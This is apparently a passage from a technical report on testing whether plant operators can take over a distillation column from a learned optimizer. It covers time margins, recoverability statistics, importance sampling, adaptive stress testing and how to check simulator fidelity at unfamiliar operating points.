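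Time available and time required have to be counted from the same moment. The NRC's fire guidance measures time available from the cue for action, so it leaves out the period before anyone could have noticed the problem. If the cue in the column comes at the end of the 4 minutes of detection, 16 minutes are available and 12 are required, so the margin is still 4 minutes. A tester who compared 20 minutes available with 12 required would overstate the margin as 8 minutes. Counting from the initiating event is safer for a learned optimizer, because wrong steering may produce no clear cue.

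A process plant with a learned optimizer has no real alternative to timing its own crews to find out how long they need. The 1994 ANS standard specifies time intervals, but they are minimums that a reactor's design must allow before its safety analysis can rely on an operator instead of an automatic system. The standard expressly excludes using them as actual operator times in procedures or training. In 1995 an advisory committee to the NRC recommended against using the standard to settle a safety issue, because its technical basis wasn't available for review. The team behind the fire guidance found the standard's data too broad and probably too conservative, and the 2016 guidance warns that the intervals come from tests on analogue controls. The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), has a different scope and includes methods for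 calculating and validating the time requirements of particular actions.

### A time budget from ships' captains

In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), Wróbel, Formela and colleagues tried to quantify takeovers in shipping by surveying 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. From the captain's point of view, the ship has been running by itself until that call.

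In their most recent emergency, the captains recalled taking 3.2 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation, out of 10.3 minutes available. In their most stressful one, they recalled taking 3.1 minutes out of 8.1. The 7 and 5 minutes left over aren't a margin in the column's sense, because the captain still had to act and a large ship is slow to turn or stop. The figures also come from memory, and people are poor at remembering how long things took in an emergency.

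The survey is more informative about diagnosis. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 captains thought the junior officer's handover was effective, but only 18 thought the same of the bridge's alarms and messages. An operator who takes over from an optimizer has no junior officer to explain what has been happening, so diagnosis times estimated from ordinary shift handovers will probably be too low.

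### When crews differ

The calculation above uses a single response time of 16 minutes, but crews vary. The captains' averages also hide variation. The captains said they generally need a mean of 2.9 minutes in an emergency, but the slowest answers reached 10 minutes, longer than the average time available in the most stressful cases. The NRC acknowledges that an all-or-nothing comparison of time needed with time available may not work when the time is short and the task is complicated.

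The objection is right about single times, but the tester can keep the method by replacing the single time with a distribution. Nuclear analysts have long done this with time-reliability curves, which relate elapsed time to the chance that operators have responded. Wu (1999), in *A Study on Modeling Nuclear Power Plant Operator's Cognitive Behaviors*, derived separate curves for detecting and for diagnosing faults from a laboratory experiment on a simulated reactor. Separate curves show which stage a plant needs to improve. For example, an alarm can help a crew that is slow to detect a fault, but it may do little for one that can't diagnose it.

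For a given state $s$, recoverability then becomes

$$R(s) = P\big(T_{\text{required}} < T_{\text{available}}(s)\big)$$

Suppose that the column's crews have a median time required of 16 minutes, and that about two-thirds of them fall between 12 and 22 minutes. With a lognormal distribution, a common choice for task times because it has a long tail of slow cases, the starting levels compare like this:

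| Level at dropout | Time available | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 32 minutes | 99% |
| 51% | 26 minutes | 95% |
| 60% | 20 minutes | 77% |
| 66% | 16 minutes | 50% |
| 78% | 8 minutes | 1% |

Nearly one crew in four would now fail to recover from the 60% state, which looked safe with 4 minutes to spare. At 66%, where a typical crew has no margin, half would fail. At 42%, the limit set by the factor of two, about 1% would fail, but that rate depends on the assumed spread. If crews varied more, so that two-thirds of them took between about 10 and 26 minutes, about 8% would fail there.

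The criterion therefore also needs a minimum acceptable recoverability for the plant. If that minimum were 95%, the level in this column would have to stay at or below about 51%, well below the 78% that the optimizer chooses.

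## Choosing which of the optimizer's states to test

An optimizer takes a plant through thousands of states in a year, but crews have time to try recovering from a few dozen at most. The tester's choice of states largely determines the result. In the column example, the same crews would recover nearly every time from a level of 42% and almost never from 78%.

### Where candidate states come from

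The obvious source of test states is the log of the live optimizer. Its states are realistic, since the plant has been in them, but it contains only what has happened so far. The 35-day run at Yokkaichi took place in January and February, so its log would have given a tester no summer states. Control Global reports that over the following year the software also handled seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C and daily changes in the feed. Even a long log has few unusual states, because chemical plants typically operate within a narrow range of desired conditions, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Control of Complex Chemical Processes* points out.

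A tester can get more variety by running the optimizer and simulator connected for simulated months, with changing feed, weather and energy prices. Prices matter because many optimizers run a plant differently when steam is expensive. In *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures*, Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka (2019) describe a useful way to vary a disturbance. Their simulated vinyl acetate plant has 36 built-in malfunctions, such as pump failures and heavy rain. For a change in feed pressure, they drew three numbers at random: the size of the change (90% to 120% of normal), the time it took to build up (up to 30 minutes) and the delay before anyone responded (up to an hour).

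Such runs inherit the errors of the process model. They may also miss the way real disturbances occur together, since a tester who draws weather and feed independently will get some combinations that never happen and too few of others that do. A little evidence suggests that this matters. Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka (2022), in *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation*, trained software to estimate the purity of the feed to a methanol column. On the only real day they had for evaluation, the mean squared error was 2.3 after training on a mix of real and simulated days, compared with 4.0 after training on simulated days alone. They suggest that this is because the real data had more realistic patterns of change.

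The remaining source is an algorithm that searches for disturbances leading to states from which the plant is hard to recover. It can find dangerous states that would take decades to appear in a log. But the search doesn't show how often those states occur, and without a penalty for unlikely events it may produce states the plant will never reach. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) guides a search with critical states that experts have named, and a plant's senior operators could probably list the states they would least like to take over from the optimizer.

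### Five states from one year

Suppose that engineers record the state of the hypothetical column every hour for a year, which gives 8,760 states. For each one, they measure the distance to the most similar hour in the record from the years when operators ran the column by hand. They have to compare whole states rather than single readings, because the operators may have seen a level of 70% and a low steam flow separately but never both at once.

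The engineers scale the distance so that 1 marks the edge of earlier manual operation. By this measure, 2,628 of the states (30%) lie outside it. Many of these are nearly identical, because the column changes little from one hour to the next, so the engineers sort them into five groups and pick one real hour to represent each. (An average over the group could be a state that can't exist, with flows that don't balance.)

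| Test state | Hours in the year | Level | Rise after dropout, points per minute | Time available | Distance from manual operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful waste heat | 1,314 | 78% | 1.5 | 8 minutes | 2.1 |
| Hot weather | 657 | 72% | 1.5 | 12 minutes | 1.6 |
| Very low steam | 394 | 60% | 1.5 | 20 minutes | 4.0 |
| Light feed | 210 | 66% | 1.0 | 24 minutes | 2.5 |
| Rainstorm | 53 | 80% | 2.5 | 4 minutes | 1.3 |

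For the other 6,132 hours of the year, the optimizer stays within the operators' old range. The rainstorm state leaves operators the least time to respond, but it is fairly familiar because they dealt with high levels in storms when they ran the column themselves.

A load change that takes 20 minutes can start and finish between two hourly records, so the tester should also take states from the middle of such changes.

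### Matching the states to the claim

To measure the average risk, meaning the chance that a crew fails when the optimizer drops out at a random moment, the test should include states in the proportions in which they occur in the plant. Out of 40 runs, 28 would then start from familiar states, 6 from plentiful waste heat, 3 from hot weather, 2 from very low steam and 1 from light feed. None would start from the rainstorm. Skipping the 28 familiar runs would give the average for only 30% of the year.

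Weighting states by hours also assumes that a dropout is equally likely in every hour. If lightning tends to knock out the server, the rainstorm state should get much more weight than its 53 hours would give it.

A tester who wants to know the effect of unfamiliarity should choose by distance from manual operation, which points to the very-low-steam state. The crews also need a familiar state for comparison that gives them the same 20 minutes, such as the column's old operating point at 60%. If crews recover from it 77% of the time but from the low-steam state only 50%, unfamiliarity is the likely reason. The waste-heat state would be a poor choice because it is unfamiliar and also leaves only 8 minutes, so the tester couldn't tell which of the two had caused a failure.

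A search for the worst case selects the rainstorm, the state that gives crews the least time to react. If one crew fails there, that refutes the claim that crews can always recover the column. The failure is almost no evidence about the average risk, though, because the state occurs in 0.6% of hours. A success wouldn't show that crews can recover from every state, since a crew that recognises a storm and reacts quickly could still misread the low-steam state.

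Engineers who test autonomous vehicles and aircraft systems make similar distinctions. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues) lists three separate tasks: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. It doesn't list the comparison between familiar and unfamiliar states, presumably because the methods it covers test machines rather than people's experience.

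One set of runs can serve more than one purpose. The tester could run eight crews from each of the five states and weight the results by the hours the plant spends in each state, so that a failure from the waste-heat state counts about 25 times as much as one from the rainstorm. If the tester adds familiar states as a sixth group, the weighted result estimates the average for the whole year.

### Importance sampling

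This weighting is a simple form of importance sampling, which means testing dangerous states more often than they occur and then correcting for it. It's most useful when failures are rare. In the column as it stands, failures are common because nearly every crew would fail from 78%. But if engineers lowered the optimizer's target level until only the 53 rainstorm hours were dangerous, and 60% of dropouts in those hours ended in a trip, a dropout at a random hour would have a 0.36% chance of ending in a trip. Of 200 dropouts simulated at random hours, only about one would fall in a rainstorm, so the estimate would be nearly useless.

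Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, apply the method to a closely related problem. They start with a set of states that a simplified model predicts to be safe, and estimate how often those states fail in a more accurate one. Applied to the column, the procedure goes like this:

1. The tester writes down the probability $p(s)$ of each state in normal operation. Here it is 1/8,760 for every hour.
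2. A search finds roughly where the failures are. Dietrich and colleagues fit a cheap statistical model to the runs so far and use it to choose the next one. Most choices fall near the predicted border between success and failure, where the model is least certain, and some are random.
3. The tester mixes a distribution $g(s)$, which covers only the dangerous region, with the normal one: $q(s) = \alpha\,g(s) + (1-\alpha)\,p(s)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, half the runs start in rainstorms and half at random hours.
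4. After the runs, the tester multiplies each failure by a weight that undoes the bias, and takes the average:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(s_i)}{q(s_i)}\,f(s_i)$$

Here $f$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a recovery. A rainstorm hour has a weight of about 0.012, and any other hour 2. If 60 of the 100 deliberate rainstorm runs fail and no other run fails, the estimate is 60 × 0.012 / 200, or 0.36%, which is correct.

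The random half of the runs guards against a mistake in step 2. A single failure outside the rainstorms would add a full percentage point to the estimate and would strongly suggest that the search had missed something. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, warn that a badly chosen $q$ can give a less reliable estimate than plain random sampling. They also use the same runs to locate the failures and estimate their probability, to try to reduce the number of runs needed from thousands to hundreds.

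Even hundreds of runs are too many for human crews, and a guarantee requires even more. With 200 runs, Dietrich and colleagues' formula for an upper limit at 95% confidence puts the column's failure rate below about 9%, which is hardly informative. With 10,000 runs in the same proportions, the limit falls to about 0.55%.

Another difficulty is the number of variables. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test self-driving cars, reports that practitioners see the many dimensions of a driving scenario as a key limitation of such methods. A plant's state can have thousands of dimensions. But the tester only needs to sample the causes of the state, such as feed, weather, prices and the moment of dropout, and let the optimizer and the simulator produce the state from them.

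### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way to reach a failure. A reinforcement learning algorithm controls the system's surroundings and learns to make the system fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues used this method in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) to find near mid-air collisions in simulations of a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft.

On the column, each run would start from an ordinary state with the optimizer in control. At every step the algorithm picks a disturbance, such as rain, a change of feed or the loss of the optimizer, from a model that gives the probability of each. After a dropout, a simulated operator tries to recover the column. The run ends with a trip or at a time limit, and the algorithm receives a score:

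$$G = \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid s_t) + \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the column trips} \\ -d & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

The first term sums the log probabilities of the disturbances $x_t$, so unlikely events lower the score. $R_E$ is a fixed reward for a failure. The miss distance $d$ measures how close a successful run came to failing. For the column, it could be the gap between the highest level and the 90% limit. A run that peaks at 88% then loses 2 points and one that peaks at 84% loses 6, so the score guides the search even before it finds a failure. The algorithm increasingly focuses on disturbances that have scored well.

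Suppose the search finds two ways to trip the column. One requires both a cloudburst (1 in 100) and a sudden change of feed (1 in 50), which gives a log probability of about −8.5. The other requires an instrument fault with a probability of 1 in 100,000, or a log probability of about −11.5. The search would return the first because it is more likely to happen.

The algorithm doesn't need access to the simulator's internals. In one version by Lee and colleagues, it only sets the seeds of the random number generator, and anyone can recreate a failure by replaying the same seeds. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to ship simulators assembled from closed components. The adapted algorithm receives only part of the simulated state, so it has a memory of earlier observations. It could also stress-test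 a different version of the ship's collision-avoidance system, so a plant might be able to reuse a search after retraining its optimizer.

*ROBOGATE* (2026), a framework for testing robots, describes the method's search over sequences of events, rather than fixed configurations, as a limitation. For a plant this is an advantage, because the sequence supplies the history the tester needs to restore the state for a crew.

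Lee and colleagues' differential version seems especially well suited to learned optimizers. It runs two simulations and searches for events that cause a failure in one but not the other. One simulated column could run under the optimizer and the other at the operators' old settings, with the same weather and feed. The search would then find the failures the optimizer has added, in which the simulated operator can handle a dropout from the old settings but not from the optimizer's state.

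The method still produces examples of failures rather than a failure rate, and an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that the column is safe. *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) combines the method with importance sampling, using the failures the search has learned to produce to decide where to sample.

### A simulated operator as a screen

Both methods need something to stand in for the crew. A very simple model may be enough for a first pass. With the times from the earlier example, the simulated operator notices a problem once the level has risen 6 points, diagnoses it for 6 minutes and acts for 3, and the level stops rising 3 minutes later. For a starting level $L$ and a rate of rise $r$, the peak is

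$$L_{\text{peak}} = L + 6 + 12r$$

The column trips at 90%. The low-steam and light-feed states peak at 84% and pass. The hot-weather state would reach 96%, the waste-heat state 102% and the rainstorm state 116%, so all three trip the column. A better version would draw the times at random and make the operator's moves in the full simulator. Simulating half an hour from each of the 8,760 states would cover 4,380 hours of plant time, which ten computers running the model at 20 times real speed would finish in about a day.

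More elaborate models exist. In *The HUNTER Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis Tool*, Ulrich, Boring and colleagues describe a virtual nuclear operator that works through the plant's written procedures alongside a plant model. In *Human Error and Performance Modeling With Virtual Operator Model (HUNTER)*, Lew, Boring and Ulrich (2023) connected this operator to a simplified reactor simulator to estimate how quickly and reliably real operators would perform. For chemical plants, in *Human Model-Based Dynamic Evaluation for Alarm System in Chemical Plant*, Liu, Noda and Nishitani built a virtual operator that simulates perception, memory, reasoning and movement, and used it to evaluate alarms.

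The tester should also check, as with the Nanjing accident, whether anyone could recover the plant from the state. In the vinyl acetate simulator, the reinforcement learning agent that Kubosawa and colleagues trained corrected a pressure upset within a few minutes, while the standard controller still hadn't corrected it after 30. If such an agent can't recover the plant from a state after long training, a crew probably can't either, and the engineers should keep the optimizer out of that state without testing a crew on it. All five of the column's states pass this check. Even in the rainstorm, an immediate correction would stop the level at 87.5%.

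A simulated operator may share its designers' assumptions about real ones. HUNTER's operator follows existing procedures, which engineers wrote for the situations they foresaw, and those may not include a state that only the optimizer would choose. The operator built by Liu and colleagues diagnoses faults from a table that links failures to symptoms, but the same failure may have different symptoms in an unfamiliar state. Jin, Kurooka and colleagues, in *Modeling and simulation of human errors in plant operations*, found that their model of operators' oversights agreed qualitatively with observations of real plant operation. That's encouraging, but those observations came from situations that people had already been in.

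If the tester gave crews only the states that failed the screen, nobody would discover a state that had passed by mistake. The low-steam state could be one. It passes the column's screen with 6 points to spare, assuming that diagnosis takes 6 minutes in every state. But diagnosis is most likely to take longer in this state because it is the least familiar of the five, and 4 more minutes would be enough to trip the column.

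Crews should therefore also try a random sample of the states that passed, perhaps one run in five, for the same reason that importance sampling keeps some of its runs random. The tester can then compare the crews' times with the model's and correct the model. Another easy precaution is to repeat the screen with diagnosis times doubled and see which states change from pass to fail.

### Restoring the state in the simulator

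The tester can save a snapshot of a candidate state that came from a simulator run, but has to rebuild one that came from the plant's log. The log contains only what the plant measures, so it won't include, for example, the composition of the liquid on each tray of a column or the heat escaping through the walls.

Kubosawa and colleagues (2022) estimated these hidden quantities for a real methanol column at a Mitsui Chemicals training centre, using the column's operator training simulator. The simulator received the same control inputs as the column. Every five minutes, a reinforcement learning agent adjusted the simulated feed purity and the heat loss at the top and bottom so that the simulated temperatures and product flow matched the real ones. Once they match, the simulator's internal state is a reasonable estimate of the column's and can be the starting point for another simulation.

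The estimates swung widely at first, because the agent didn't know the column's initial state. From about the third laboratory sample onward, the error was generally below 2%. A tester should therefore start the matching well before the hour of interest. *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control using Neural ODE Replicas of Dynamic Simulators* (Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka) describes a different method, which makes the estimate from the last 10 minutes of readings and updates it every minute.

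No method of this kind can tell apart two causes that have the same effect. Kubosawa and colleagues explain that an error in the steam meter and a change in heat loss can produce the same temperatures. So the column's very-low-steam state might be real, or the meter might be reading low. The tester could restore both versions of the state and check whether the simulated operator does equally well in each.

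Matching the temperatures and flows at one moment is still not enough, for several reasons:

- **Slow inventories.** The crew's options depend on equipment that changes over hours or months. If the tank below the column is nearly full, they can't drain the column into it. Fukano, Yokoyama and Yahata, in *MIRROR PLANT On-line Plant Simulator and its Applications*, describe a simulator that follows a live plant and re-estimates the wear of its catalyst once a day.
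- **Controller memory.** When a reading sits exactly at its setpoint, the integral term of the PID formula is the only thing holding the valve open. If the tester restores the valve at 40% but sets the integral to zero, the valve will close as soon as the run starts, and the crew will have to deal with an upset that the test itself caused. The controllers also need the right setpoints, tuning, alarm limits and manual or automatic modes, which Fukano and colleagues' simulator handles as well. If the optimizer stays connected, it needs its own memory too.
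- **Trend history.** Operators judge a reading partly by its path over the past few hours. Blank trends would hide the fact that the optimizer has been cutting steam all morning, and would also warn the crew that something is about to happen.
- **Pending alarms.** An alarm that someone acknowledged two hours ago shouldn't sound again when the run starts. One that is waiting for its delay timer should sound when the timer runs out.

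The simplest way to get all of this right is to load a state from, say, eight hours earlier and run the simulator forward with the optimizer in control, using the recorded weather and feed. At 20 times real speed, this takes 24 minutes. The optimizer may reach a slightly different state from the one it reached in the plant, so the tester should compare the result with the log. The tester should also run the simulator at normal speed for a few minutes before the crew comes in. If a valve jumps or an alarm sounds and the log doesn't show it, something is still missing from the restored state.

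## Checking the simulator at unfamiliar operating points

Once the tester restores a state, the simulator's model determines what happens next. If the simulated column fills more slowly than the real one would, crews will pass a test they would fail in the plant. Engineers normally find such errors by comparing the simulator with plant records, but a state that operators have never run by hand may have few or no useful records.

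### What has to match the plant

Simulator fidelity has three parts: physical response, controls and displays, and demands on the crew.

Physical response means the simulated levels, temperatures and flows move in the right direction, by the right amount and at the right speed. Controls and displays include the screens, alarms and interlocks. These have become easier to reproduce because some simulators can copy the live control system's logic and graphics, as Bamber explained in *Operator Training Simulators* (2025), a Yokogawa white paper. For a recovery test, the copy also needs the optimizer's screen and the alarm that signals a dropout.

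The demands on the crew depend on how many people are on shift, what else they have to do and how they reach colleagues outside the control room. Under the Chinese standard *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training and Examination* (National Energy Administration, 2021), designers should consider even the lighting, the furniture and anything that blocks the view. An operator watching only one column will probably notice a rising level sooner than one who is also running three other units and answering the telephone.

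A recovery test needs a simulator with realistic physical responses, screens and workload, because a few minutes can decide the result. The physical response determines how much time the crew has, while the screens and workload mostly affect how quickly the crew detects and diagnoses the problem. A simulator that is weak in any of these can still teach operators something.

Simulating the speed of the plant's response accurately matters more than matching its steady readings. In the hypothetical column, where the level rises 1.5 points a minute after a dropout, a one-point error in the starting level changes the time available by 40 seconds. If the real level rises 2 points a minute instead of 1.5, a crew starting from 60% has 15 minutes instead of 20. Emerson's *Practical Requirements for Dynamic Simulator Accuracy* (2010), a blog post from a company that sells simulators, gives dynamic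 response the same priority in training.

An early nuclear requirement in NRC files was that the operator should not observe a difference between the simulator's indications and the control room's. This test is sensible for familiar conditions, but it doesn't work for a state chosen by an optimizer, because operators who have never run the plant there don't know what the indications should look like.

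### Physics-based and data-fitted models

A first-principles model calculates the plant's behaviour from the conservation of mass and energy, together with equations for boiling, flow and heat transfer. A data-fitted model, such as a neural network, reproduces patterns in past records. Either can be accurate at operating points close to those in the records.

At unfamiliar operating points, the first-principles model has an advantage. Even if operators never let the column's level go above 70%, an extra 100 kilograms of liquid will still raise the level by an amount that follows from the shape of the vessel. A model fitted to data has no such constraint unless its designers add one, and it may continue a straight line where the real response bends. For this reason, the Nanjing simulator probably can't reproduce a dump.

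But first-principles models also rely on a lot of fitting. Emerson points out that no process responds exactly as the equations predict, so engineers tune the models to plant or design data. For instance, they might adjust the heat transfer in a dirty exchanger until the simulated temperatures match the real ones. They only know that the adjustment works under the conditions in which they made it.

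Simplifications cause similar trouble. Cuypers and colleagues say that BASF may replace a valve's true curve with a straight line in its cheaper simulators. The line could be accurate when the valve is half open but badly wrong when it is nearly shut, as the steam valve probably is in the column's very-low-steam state.

The software may also have errors. Sloley, a columnist for *Chemical Processing*, describes a commercial simulator that used an obsolete conversion between two laboratory distillation methods. The conversion gave impossible results in some situations, yet it persisted for years even though the problem was well known.

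A first-principles model is therefore the better choice for a recovery test, but engineers still have to check it near the states they plan to use.

### Why an optimizer finds the simulator's errors

Suppose engineers train an optimizer on a simulator and reward it for using less steam. In effect, training compares many operating points and favours those with the lowest simulated steam use. A point may score well because it is efficient or because the simulator underestimates the steam it needs. Picking the best score favours both kinds of point, so the chosen one usually uses more steam than the simulator predicts. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

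The effect can be large. If ten operating points all need the same amount of steam, and a model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3%, the best-looking point will seem 4.6% better than it is, on average. With 100 points, it will seem 7.5% better. Neighbouring operating points share much of their error, so the effect would grow more slowly in a real plant, but training may cover far more than 100 points.

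This matters most for recovery when the same error makes a state look both efficient and safe. Suppose 3,500 kilograms of liquid reach the bottom of the column each minute after a dropout from 78%. In the simulator, 2,500 kilograms boil off and 850 leave through the drain valve. The remaining 150 raise the level by 1.5 points a minute, since each point holds 100 kilograms.

Now suppose that the model overestimates how much waste heat the column recovers at high levels, and only 2,450 kilograms a minute actually boil off. Then 200 kilograms stay behind each minute, and the level rises by 2 points a minute. A 2% error in the boiling rate means that the real level rises a third faster than the simulated one. During training, the same error pushed the optimizer toward high levels. In the drill, the crew has 8 minutes, but with the real column they would have 6.

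If the same model is used to train the optimizer and run the drill, the drill can't reveal this error. Testing more crews wouldn't help, because every crew would face the same slow-filling column.

Running the optimizer on the real plant removes some of these errors. The 40% steam saving at Yokkaichi was measured, so a mistake in the simulator can't explain it. A year of live operation also gives engineers plenty of data from states that are unfamiliar to the operators. But the optimizer corrects the level throughout, so the log contains very little information about how fast the level would rise if the corrections stopped, and a recovery test depends on that rate.

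The problem is also milder if the optimizer learned from plant records instead of a simulator. It will still tend to choose points where its own model overestimates performance, but there is no particular reason to expect the training simulator to contain the same errors.

### The agent at Shell Scotford

A project at Shell's Scotford site in Canada addressed part of this problem by using two simulations. According to AVEVA's *Shell* (2023), a summary of a conference talk, engineers trained a reinforcement learning agent on a cut-down simulation of a column that separates monoethylene glycol, an ingredient of antifreeze and polyester.

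After the column lost its feed, an automated procedure handed control to the agent. The agent had to stabilize the column in total reflux, in which all the condensed vapour runs back down and no product leaves. When the feed returned, it had to restart the column, using as little energy as possible throughout. The engineers then tested the agent on a version of the plant's operator training simulator and compared its performance with benchmark data from operators. Its performance was highly satisfactory in most cases, and in some it controlled the process more tightly than the benchmark.

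Running the agent on the second, fuller simulator was a better test than running it again on the cut-down model it was trained on. If the agent had relied on a quirk of the cut-down model, it would probably have done worse on the fuller one.

However, the test couldn't expose errors that the two models shared. AVEVA doesn't describe how they were related, but a cut-down model commonly inherits equipment data and equations from the full one. According to NVIDIA's *Spotlight*, engineers use AVEVA Dynamic Simulation to build operator training simulators, and it was also used to train an agent that stabilized a simulated distillation column twice as fast as a manual operator. The post lists the ability to train, test and prove such agents entirely off-line as a key advantage, but off-line tests can't prove that the model is right.

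The Scotford summary also reports no trial on the real column and no run in which a person took over from the agent. The operators' data showed how well people handle the upset themselves, not whether they could take over partway through the agent's attempt. The engineers could have tested this with the same equipment by stopping the agent during the restart and handing control to an operator.

### What the standards require

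Before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear plants often had no training simulator, and many existing simulators were too generic. *The evolution of the Human Systems and Simulation Laboratory in nuclear power* (Hall, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) describes simulated control rooms that didn't match the trainees' own, procedures that sometimes didn't work on the simulator, and little practice with abnormal events. After the accident, US regulators made plant simulators compulsory.

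The main standard for nuclear power plant training simulators is ANSI/ANS-3.5. Its current edition, *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training and Examination* (2018), was reaffirmed in 2024. The NRC proposed to endorse this edition in a draft guide, *Nuclear Power Plant Simulation Facilities for Use in Operator Training, License Examinations* (2026).

The most useful public explanation of the requirements is a set of answers the NRC gave simulator staff in 2003 and 2004, when the 1998 edition was in use. The simulator has to respond realistically when operators act correctly, act wrongly or do nothing, and it may not violate the laws of physics. Certain steady-state values must be within 2%. In malfunctions, each variable has to move in the same direction as in the plant. The simulator must produce exactly the alarms and automatic actions that the plant would. Staff have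 to test each scenario before using it for training or examination.

These requirements are weakest in the conditions that matter most for a recovery test. The NRC accepted that detailed comparisons of trends may be impractical deep into an emergency. If no data exist, it expects experts to confirm at least that the trends move in the right direction and the right alarms sound. The hypothetical column would pass that check even with the wrong heat recovery, because its level rises in both versions and the same alarms sound, but at different times.

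The standard also covers only training and examination. But in the foreword to the 2018 edition, the American Nuclear Society (2019) encourages using the standard to help develop and test simulators for other purposes, so a tester could reasonably borrow from it.

A standard for coal, oil and gas power stations also has a requirement on timing. As Emerson quotes it, the simulator's critical values at full power must match the plant's to within 2% of the instrument's range, and the time of a transient must be within 20% of the plant's.

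Chemical plants seem to rely more on company practice. Cuypers and colleagues write that engineers must validate the dynamic model against plant data, typically one section at a time. Working by section keeps the task manageable, but it could miss an error in how sections affect each other, such as through the waste heat that one unit supplies to another. For a plant still under construction, BASF compares the model with the steady-state heat and material balances from the design. Engineers are in much the same position with an operating point that nobody has used, because they can calculate the steady state but have no plant transients to compare with the model.

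### How a 20% error changes the verdict

In the earlier example, a starting level of 51% just met a requirement of 95% recoverability. That verdict assumed the simulator's rate of 1.5 points a minute. With the same crews, the results for the real column depend on its true rate:

| True rise, points per minute | Time available from 51% | Recoverability from 51% | Highest level that meets 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
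| 1.2 | 32.5 minutes | 99% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 26 minutes | 95% | 51% |
| 1.8 | 21.7 minutes | 84% | 43% |
| 2.0 | 19.5 minutes | 75% | 38% |

The first three rows are all within the power-station standard's 20% tolerance on timing. A simulator could therefore meet that standard while the real failure rate was anywhere from 1% to 16%. At 1.8 points a minute, the 51% state changes from pass to fail.

The last row corresponds to the 2% error in boiling. That error might pass a steady-state check, because 2% of a flow can't be more than 2% of the instrument's range. It has such a large effect because the rate at which the level rises depends on a small difference between large flows. Many inventories in a process plant change in the same way, so a tester shouldn't take good steady-state agreement as evidence that the timing is right.

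These figures assume that crews need the same time at every rate of rise. A faster rise is probably easier to notice, which would recover a little of the loss. From 60%, for example, a typical crew that noticed the 2-point rise a minute sooner would need 15 minutes instead of 16, but it would have only 15, which still leaves no margin.

A cautious tester can test crews at the fast end of the plausible range of rates. If engineers can't rule out 1.8 points a minute, they can adjust the model to produce that rate and see whether crews still recover.

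### Flight simulators beyond the stall

Aviation had the same problem with stalls, in which a wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. Pilots historically trained in simulators only within the normal flight envelope, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The simulators' models were good there, and manufacturers had less reason to make them accurate beyond it.

Engineers knew about the gap early on. *Simulation Study of a Commercial Transport Airplane During Stall and Post-Stall Flight* (2004), from a NASA programme, compared a twin-jet's standard training model with a version extended to steep angles. Pilots' comments and a preliminary comparison with flight data favoured the extended model.

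After a Colgan Air flight crashed in 2009, Congress required airlines to train pilots in full stalls. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) concluded that many existing simulators might not represent the aircraft well enough for this training, and that poor simulator fidelity may have contributed to several accidents. The FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards for Extended Envelope and Adverse Weather* (2016) set new technical requirements. From March 12, 2019, airlines could use an existing simulator for full-stall training only if it had an additional qualification. The agency estimated that modifying existing simulators for the new training would cost $72.7 million.

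Process plant operators could copy the idea of qualifying a simulator for particular tasks, because a simulator that is good enough for practising start-ups may not be good enough for testing recovery from the very-low-steam state.

Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues report in *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training* that the standard model of a Boeing 737-800 concentrated on behaviour up to the stall warning. It treated the aircraft as symmetrical, so in a wings-level stall the simulated aircraft mostly pitched, whereas real aircraft typically roll as well. Boeing built a better model from hundreds of stalls in flight. Another firm built one without flight data, using computed aerodynamics, wind tunnel results from similar aircraft and the advice of an experienced test pilot.

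Schroeder and colleagues then divided 45 airline pilots into three groups, trained each group on one of these three models, and tested all the pilots on the model built from flight data. Many of the average differences between groups were not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that building a model without flight data appears feasible.

That's encouraging for plants with little data, but the result only partly applies to recovery tests. The pilots learned a technique that starts with pushing the nose down, whichever model they train on. A recovery test measures whether operators have enough time to recover, so its result depends more on the model. With only 15 pilots in each group, the experiment could also have missed moderate differences. And Boeing could supply a trustworthy model for the final check, but a plant at a new operating point has no such model.

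### Checks before the first crew

The tester should begin with mass and energy balances because they take little effort and can rule out a model immediately. At each test state, the mass and energy entering each vessel must equal what leaves plus what accumulates. The tester should repeat the calculation during a simulated dropout, when errors in the dynamics are more likely to appear. A model can pass these checks and still be wrong. For example, the column's mass balance closes whether 2,450 or 2,500 kilograms boil off, because whatever doesn't boil off stays in the vessel.

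The next check is to replay recorded upsets. Engineers enter the recorded weather, feed and valve movements into the simulator and compare the simulated trends with the real ones, especially their timing. They should choose upsets as close as possible to the test state and keep them out of the data used for tuning. The simulated equipment must also be in the same condition as the real equipment was at the time. Nuclear plants do something similar after real events, and in a 2022 draft of its simulator guide the NRC encouraged them to do it within 120 days.

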